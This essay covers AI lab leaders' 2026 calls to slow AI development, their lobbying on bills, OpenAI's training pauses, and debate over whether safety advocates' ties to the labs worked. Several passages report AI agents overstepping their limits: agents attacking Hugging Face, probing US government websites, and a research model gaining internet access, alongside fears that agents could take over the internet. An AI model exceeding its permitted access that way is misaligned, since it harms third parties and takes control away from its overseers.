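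Amodei went further on 12 September, when he wrote that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, so they could check how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help because some coordination might be illegal without it. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and by November it was working with embedded evaluators.

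Altman agreed within hours, and Musk and Hassabis backed the general direction. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the warnings as running into "political intransigence" in Washington. Later that month President Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

The administration responded with a one-page voluntary agreement, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House on 29 September. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the agreement calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei called it "a start". The agreement is closer to the Asilomar principles than to a law, although this time a government asked for the signatures.

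On 30 November the leaders tried again, and Amodei outlined legislation that would require labs to assess risks, submit to independent audits and accept embedded evaluators. The government could block dangerous training or releases, and a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his reason for wanting a law: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it".

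Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal the same day. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they wanted labs to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up. Hassabis endorsed British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

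None of the leaders proposed stopping. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, its benefits are so large, and he thinks it can be built safely.

Amodei's position is consistent, but pacing differs from pausing only in degree. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 five months apart. A wait of 60 to 90 days would take up roughly 40% to 60% of a gap that long, though a lab could keep working with its older models in the meantime. That would be a serious restraint and would give a serious advantage to a competitor who ignored it, so Amodei's worry about authoritarian states applies to his own plan too, though less strongly.

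### Where the leaders got their views

Some lab leaders were worried about AI before any safety advocate could have tried to persuade them. Shane Legg ended his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, by warning that a superintelligent machine would come close to "absolute power". Two years later he co-founded DeepMind, and he brought Hassabis into the circle of people who worried about AI, so DeepMind's founders were already concerned when safety advocates later befriended them.

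In August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Hassabis had by then been warning him about AI for some time. Altman praised the same book in his February 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, where he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". OpenAI did not exist yet, so he had no lab of his own to promote, but within three months he was using the danger as a reason to start one.

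Altman's posts also contain the best evidence for personal contact. At the end of the second, he thanked the people who had read drafts, including Holden Karnofsky, Luke Muehlhauser (who then ran Yudkowsky's research institute) and "especially" Amodei. These readers may have sharpened his argument or made him more confident about publishing it. But asking them to comment on a draft about superintelligence shows he was already interested in it. In 2023 Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. He meant that Yudkowsky had sped AI up, the opposite of what Yudkowsky wanted.

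Amodei's own account suggests that others did little to persuade him of the risks. He says that he joined the field in 2014 hoping to speed up medicine, quickly saw the dangers, and was working on them by 2016. But he lived with Karnofsky and Paul Christiano, who may have influenced him more than he remembers, since people tend to remember reasoning their way to a belief and forget who suggested it. At least some of the influence went the other way, because Amodei was advising Karnofsky's organisation about AI.

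Amodei says he changed his mind in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, equally out of control, could take over the entire internet. There is good reason to believe him about the causes, because he was hardly deferring to the movement that January, when he complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) that "some of the least sensible voices" on AI risk had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them.

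Amodei's employees may have influenced him more than outside friends did. More than a thousand lab staff had asked for a way to slow down in July, and Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic a few days before the September essay. Murphy (2026) noted the timing in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. The essay does not credit Coxon, and Amodei may already have been writing it when Coxon resigned. But a chief executive who needs his employees to stay has a reason to show that he is listening, whatever he privately thinks.

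So personal contact probably did more to help the leaders express their fears publicly than to create those fears, which is a useful but smaller influence. FLI and the Center for AI Safety organised the statements of 2015, 2017 and 2023 with money and people from the same small circle, and busy executives are more likely to sign something from an organisation they know.

### Commercial motives

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were shaping regulation to suit themselves. He argued that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while the many small companies that customise models cannot. This is a fair objection to a badly drafted law, but a better law could exempt small companies, as California's SB 53 does by placing its heaviest duties on developers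 with more than $500 million in annual revenue. VandeHei and Allen add that small models carry risks too, especially ones that users can download and strip of their safeguards, so a complete exemption would have drawbacks.

Critics who want regulation raise an objection that is harder to answer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when he asked everyone to slow down, and was about to sell shares. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thought Trump foolish to reject regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Amodei's essay gives these critics some support, because he promises that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and limiting everyone's speed tends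 to keep the leader in front.

But a self-interested proposal can still be a good one, and this motive can't explain the earlier warnings, which several of these men gave before they had a lead to protect. It also only partly fits the November plan, because a power to block training would most restrict the company with the most capable model, which in November was probably Anthropic.

### How the labs lobbied on specific bills

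A bill is a better test of lab leaders' stated concern about risk than an open letter, because complying with it has definite costs and a company has to decide whether to support it. Six days before signing the extinction statement in 2023, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the European Union's planned AI Act. He withdrew the remark within two days. TIME then revealed that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 against treating general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk.

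SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, is the most useful comparison because all four men who supported the September 2026 slowdown had a stake in it. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan and be able to shut a model down, and the attorney general could have sued them. Altman's company, OpenAI, opposed the bill, and so did Hassabis's employer, Google. After the legislature made some of the changes Anthropic wanted, Amodei told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", which fell short of an endorsement. Musk called it a tough decision but was the only one of the four to back the bill outright, even though his relations with the safety community were probably the worst. He may also have enjoyed opposing OpenAI.

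Anthropic's record has improved since then. It endorsed SB 53 in 2025 and later supported similar bills in New York and Illinois. In June 2026 Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for binding rules modelled on aviation safety. Brockman's record is harder to reconcile with the memo he signed in November. In 2025 he was among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that set out to fight strict state AI laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored New York's bill. Brockman gave as an individual, and he may have changed his mind since, but the fund discouraged legislators more than a memo is likely to encourage them.

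The leaders also had little influence over the government they were asking to act. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported in October that lawmakers and White House officials saw the leaders as a growing "political liability". Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there was still no new law. In the 2010s, many advocates had put off pushing for legislation and concentrated on people inside the labs. Once those people agreed that AI should slow down, they said they could not slow it down without legislation.

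### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI twice halted some training on its own. The first halt followed the attack on Hugging Face. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates it to July. Axios reported that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns by trial and error. The two reports may describe the same halt.

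The second was broader. Condon reported it on 26 September, a day after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's later account, attributes it instead to a research model that had gained limited internet access, and says the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. If those dates are right, training had been suspended for several days before the public heard about it. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again in future.

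These pauses went further than anything the lab leaders had signed between 2015 and 2023, because they left expensive computers idle or moved them to other work. They were also short, and each came after OpenAI had lost control of a model. Commercial work continued. On 29 September, in the middle of the second pause, OpenAI held its annual developer conference and launched products designed to act more independently, including a personal assistant. That day Altman said OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

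No public account of either pause credits an adviser or friend with persuading Altman. OpenAI alone decided when its new safeguards were good enough to resume training.

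## How AI safety strategists reassessed the approach

Soon after Altman's return in November 2023, people who had backed the approach began arguing in public about what had gone wrong. Three years later they still disagree. Some think the strategy was a mistake. Others think it needed to be combined with outside pressure, did more good than anyone can see, or would have worked with a more trustworthy chief executive at OpenAI.

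### The charge of ingratiation

One of the harshest early criticisms came in a post on an EA forum, whose author admitted to having been as friendly towards OpenAI as anyone. The author wrote that advocates had bet tens of millions of dollars and "nearly a decade of ingratiating ourselves to OpenAI" on the belief that board seats would bring influence, and had avoided useful actions that the company might have considered hostile. This restraint may have done more harm than the loss of the money, because campaigns that never started go unnoticed, unlike a lost board seat.

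A 2022 exchange, quoted in a later forum argument over the 2017 grant, fits the charge. When someone raised the subject of nondisparagement agreements at OpenAI with Karnofsky, he replied that he did not know whether the company used them and that he had not signed one himself. He had left the board by then, but he knew people who could have told him, and OpenAI kept the terms for two more years. He may have asked around privately.

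The post proposed that advocates behave more like an ordinary pressure group. Nadella, Altman and OpenAI's staff had got their way partly because they were willing to use coercion. The post suggested writing an open letter about Altman's conduct, thoroughly investigating the allegations against him, and encouraging governments to look harder at OpenAI and Microsoft. Its author also planned awkward conversations with friends who had signed the staff letter, and compared these friends to an ExxonMobil employee who threatens to quit unless the company fires its environmental board, without knowing what the dispute is about.

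One commenter warned that Altman was a very experienced political player who had just outplayed "two quite senior EA's", and that more attacks might well backfire, so advocates should pick easier fights first. Another thought people were reading too much into the defeat, because the directors had lost inside a company where many people had profits or careers at stake, and an ambitious politician would have quite different incentives.

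Later events mostly support the more hopeful commenter. A journalist's stories led OpenAI to drop its exit terms, and two attorneys general got the company to keep its nonprofit in charge. But caution was still good advice in November 2023, because an open letter based on the post would have contained a serious error. The post's author thought the crisis began when Altman tried to purge the board of safety advocates. Sutskever later said he had wanted Altman gone long before then and had once backed removing Toner.

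If relationships with the labs made advocates passive, advocates without such ties should have spoken up sooner. If they were equally quiet before 2023, something else was responsible. Another forum writer suggested that advocates may have been quiet because AI risk was then outside the range of ideas politicians would discuss, and because the people worried about it were mostly technical. One clear case of a leader giving up something valuable because a trusted adviser asked would count against the broader claim that the approach failed.

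### Access with pressure behind it

The same writer thought the field had learned the inside game, working within a system, but neglected the outside game, putting pressure on it from outside. Animal welfare groups use both, with some negotiating small reforms while others demand liberation.

Karnofsky drew on the same movement in a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. When Open Philanthropy took up farm animal welfare, he said, many activists were handing out vegan leaflets or protesting with fake blood. The groups it funded instead asked companies, one at a time, to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. Ten protesters would show up, and the company would sign because it disliked the publicity. He thought companies had kept perhaps half the pledges or more, and that those that had not faced new protests. He considered this work the most successful programme Open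 Philanthropy had run.

Karnofsky told this story to explain why he concentrates on companies, although he thinks only government policy can bring the risk from AI down to a low level. The story supports outside pressure at least as well, since the protesters did not need to befriend any supermarket executives. He acknowledged that the method works only when the request places little burden on the company, and he wants people to find safety measures that would burden AI companies just as little. Such measures would not include the decisions people fought over hardest at OpenAI and Google. A lab that holds back its best model for six months may lose its lead, which is a much greater burden than paying a little more for eggs.

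Labs should find pressure from organised staff the hardest to ignore. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,300 employees had signed the July letter by September, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response. If so, the letter helped bring about pauses that years of private conversation had not. But both companies were also investigating serious incidents, which could explain the pauses on their own, and both were reportedly still working on more powerful models.

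Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, drew similar conclusions from OpenAI's restructuring. In *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in November 2025, he credited the two attorneys general with rejecting the company's original plan. He still thought the public had suffered a "poignant loss" because the nonprofit gave up its exclusive control over AGI. He also said a lot now depends on OpenAI's boards, so even this legal victory left the public relying on a few directors to use their powers well.

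The claim that access to lab leaders works only when combined with outside pressure could be wrong in two ways. Leaders might make expensive sacrifices without outside pressure, as Anthropic arguably did when it kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale. Or outsiders with no contacts might win the same concessions as people with access, in which case access adds nothing. OpenAI's restructuring is some evidence for the second possibility, although former employees' knowledge of the company's old promises probably helped the outsiders.

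### The defence that the benefits are hidden

Many people still think the early bet was reasonable, even though it failed. In 2017 few politicians cared about advanced AI, and $30 million helped buy a seat on the board of what became a leading AI company. After the crisis, one forum commenter doubted that the grant had been such a bad decision and blamed the failure to hold on to the board seats. Another pointed out that when the directors dismissed Altman, prediction markets showed a substantial chance that he would not return. This defence is much stronger for 2017 than for 2023, when ChatGPT had made AI a political subject and advocates had more alternatives.

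Defenders also argue that outsiders see only the failures of private work. The writer who defended the grant in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* thought it was generally hard to tell what any one director had changed. For example, the minutes may not show that a director persuaded the others before a vote.

*The invisible side of AI governance*, a 2026 essay by a co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), makes a fuller case, though about government officials. About 70% of CeSIA's work consists of private memos and letters, each for a single policymaker. The author used to arrive at meetings with an urgent prepared warning, a style the author calls "the bazooka". This worked less well than being a "useful assistant", who finds out what an official is working on that month and helps with it, even if it has little to do with catastrophic risk. The official may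 call months later with a question about that risk.

The essay reports that CeSIA got two topics added to the questionnaire for the Hiroshima AI Process, an international scheme under which AI companies report how they manage risks. The topics are whistleblower protection and the point at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable. This gain is modest, but outsiders can check it, and it is more specific than anything Karnofsky's defenders have been able to describe from his years on OpenAI's board.

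A commenter who works in the same French circles objected that mistakes in work done out of public view go uncorrected, because nobody criticises a bad private memo. If only three or four officials matter, the commenter argued, one clumsy group can spoil the relationship for everybody. The commenter added that a trusted adviser has a reason to avoid unwelcome subjects. The author agreed that an adviser who never explains the real risks becomes a sycophant, and accepted that public pressure may have helped advisers gain some of their access.

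These lessons only partly apply to lab leaders. Hearing from outsiders is part of an official's job, and officials usually don't lose money by taking good advice. A chief executive who takes the same advice may have to explain a delay to investors.

Karnofsky's case for working inside a lab also depends on what competitors would do. He told Wiblin that too many people in AI did not want to slow down, and that if Anthropic did so alone, they would think, "This is awesome!" He expected progress to slow only slightly if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* lists what he thinks a leading company can do instead: develop cheap safety measures that others might copy, try out policies that regulators could later require, and gather data on what advanced AI can do. He stressed that he was not neutral.

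His description of the competition looks less accurate after September 2026, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported Amodei's call to slow down. More leaders say they want to slow down than he assumed, but none has yet slowed down for long, so he may still be right about what they would do.

A benefit that nobody can see is hard to disprove, so people who make this defence should say what would change their minds. Court cases offer a partial test. Musk's lawsuit made years of private messages public, and the clearest sign of Karnofsky's influence in them is the thirdhand report that he offered money to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. But the lawsuit was about OpenAI's structure, so a quiet success on safety testing might never have come up. Advisers could provide better evidence by keeping a dated record of what a leader planned, what the adviser asked for and what happened next, and publishing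 it after a few years.

### Whether better vetting would have been enough

Some people think the approach was sound but its supporters backed the wrong person. Dafoe, whose original theory emphasised competence and connections, has given the most careful account of what to look for in a leader. He told 80,000 Hours that much depends on the character of the people in the room at pivotal moments in history. He would ask whether a leader understands the stakes, cares about safety, and has the technical and organisational skill to carry out a plan and the wisdom to make hard decisions under uncertainty.

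OpenAI's history gives this view some support. Four of Altman's former colleagues called him deceptive in sworn testimony, and Sutskever and Brockman already had doubts about him in September 2017. Anyone who had persuaded those two to speak frankly that autumn would have learned something important.

Sutskever testified that whoever is in charge of AGI will probably be skilled with power, which is a reason to doubt that careful selection can do very much. Anyone vetting lab leaders is choosing from people who have already won a contest that rewards this skill, and people who have it are also likely to be good at passing the vetting. Suppose that only ten in a hundred possible leaders would put safety ahead of their own power. A vetting process that recognised eight of those ten, and wrongly approved one in five of the other ninety, would approve 26 people, 18 of them wrongly. These numbers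 are invented, but a test that seems good can fail in this way when few candidates deserve to pass.

Sutskever offered this as his impression of how the world works and had no data to support it. He has founded an AI company since leaving OpenAI, so the description may apply to him.

Even a well-chosen leader has to compete. Dafoe argued in his academic work that military and economic competition forces societies to adopt technologies that many of their members would rather refuse. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained that he was joining Anthropic partly because he trusted its attitude to safety more than its competitors'. He still thought it had a serious chance of helping to cause human extinction, and that "no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk".

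If leaders' character were decisive, labs with trusted leaders would keep making sacrifices that other labs refuse to make. Anthropic has done so once very clearly, in its dispute with the Pentagon. But it also dropped its general commitment to pause, partly because competitors were moving ahead, as one would expect if competition matters more than who is in charge.

### Changes in career advice

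The clearest change in conduct is in 80,000 Hours' advice to people considering jobs at labs. Its *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* (2023) listed the "possibility of shaping the lab's approach to governance, security, and standards" among the advantages, and said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety". As late as February 2024, a staff member wrote that even a non-safety job at a lab could be the best career step for some readers.

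80,000 Hours decided that May to revise its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) and published the new version in August 2024. The guide now says that influencing a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take a job there. It recommends avoiding most roles outside safety, security and governance unless the applicant really trusts the company's leadership. It advises applicants to judge a company more by costly actions, such as large expenditures, than by its statements, and to keep enough savings and outside friends to be able to quit. It still recommends some jobs at labs because of the resources that safety staff get there.

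Some critics wanted to cut ties more completely. In July 2024 a forum user called Raemon argued in *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* that the company had been too manipulative and reckless to deserve free help with recruitment. Raemon had found private discussion of such matters "more paralyzing than helpful", and so published the post without first showing it to the people concerned.

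The job board's manager replied that the board had already cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, and that even if OpenAI were reckless, the world would be better off if nobody stole its models. Raemon asked how 80,000 Hours would know if a job with "alignment" in its title was really product work. The manager said it would count against a team if it published no relevant safety research within about a year or rewrote its stated goal to put less emphasis on safety. This is a better test than a lab leader's reputation, though it could take a year to produce a result. 80,000 Hours also rewrote its disclaimers so that a listing would look less like an endorsement.

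Carlsmith's move to Anthropic shows how a cautious applicant now handles some of these problems. Before starting, he agreed with the company that he could publish freely under his own name, except that he would need its approval for public writing about his work there. He wrote that he would treat losing that freedom as a strong reason to leave. But he accepted shares in the company, and commenters pressed him on this because his job was to help design Claude's character and he might one day have to say that a model was unsafe to release. He replied that the conflict of interest was real, but that he also cared about his own security and the good he could do with the money, and would keep thinking about it.

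### Funders, campaigners and former insiders

Funders have changed less visibly. No large funder is publicly known to have adopted a rule about board seats at labs, or about grants to companies where its staff have close friends or relatives. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy for a think tank before he joined Anthropic, but the reason he gave in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* was that he no longer did much grantmaking, not that he had changed his mind about OpenAI.

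The field's financial ties to labs may be growing. According to an employee who commented on Carlsmith's post, Anthropic matches donations three to one for relatively early staff, on up to half of their shares, and one to one for later staff, on up to a quarter. In 2017 a charity paid a lab in the hope of influencing it, whereas this money goes from a lab and its staff to charities. If much of it goes to AI safety, organisations that are supposed to judge Anthropic will depend on the company's staff and its share price.

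Campaigners have put much more effort into persuading politicians. ControlAI, a British group, has briefed more than 140 UK lawmakers, on the theory that enough worried members of parliament can force ministers to act. PauseAI campaigns in public for a halt to development. The OpenAI crisis is not the only reason for this shift, because ChatGPT had already made legislators more willing to listen. CeSIA's co-founder doubts that the same plan would work in France, where two or three people in the executive matter more than the whole parliament. The co-founder also worries that groups demanding a moratorium neglect smaller requests that might pass, such as compulsory incident reporting.

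Former lab employees were helping with this work well before Bengio urged others to leave. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells people at AI companies that they have rare influence that "may disappear soon". Its examples include Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast. It also credits current OpenAI staff with getting the company to clarify its political activities and make some commitments about them.

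Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic soon drew a response from Senator Bernie Sanders, who said that the people building AI admit it could threaten humanity's future, according to Fortune (2026). Sceptics have long suspected that such warnings are meant to make the product seem all-powerful, and Coxon insisted that his fears were not a "marketing stunt". Former employees are harder to dismiss on that ground than a lab's chief executive, at least if they have sold their shares.
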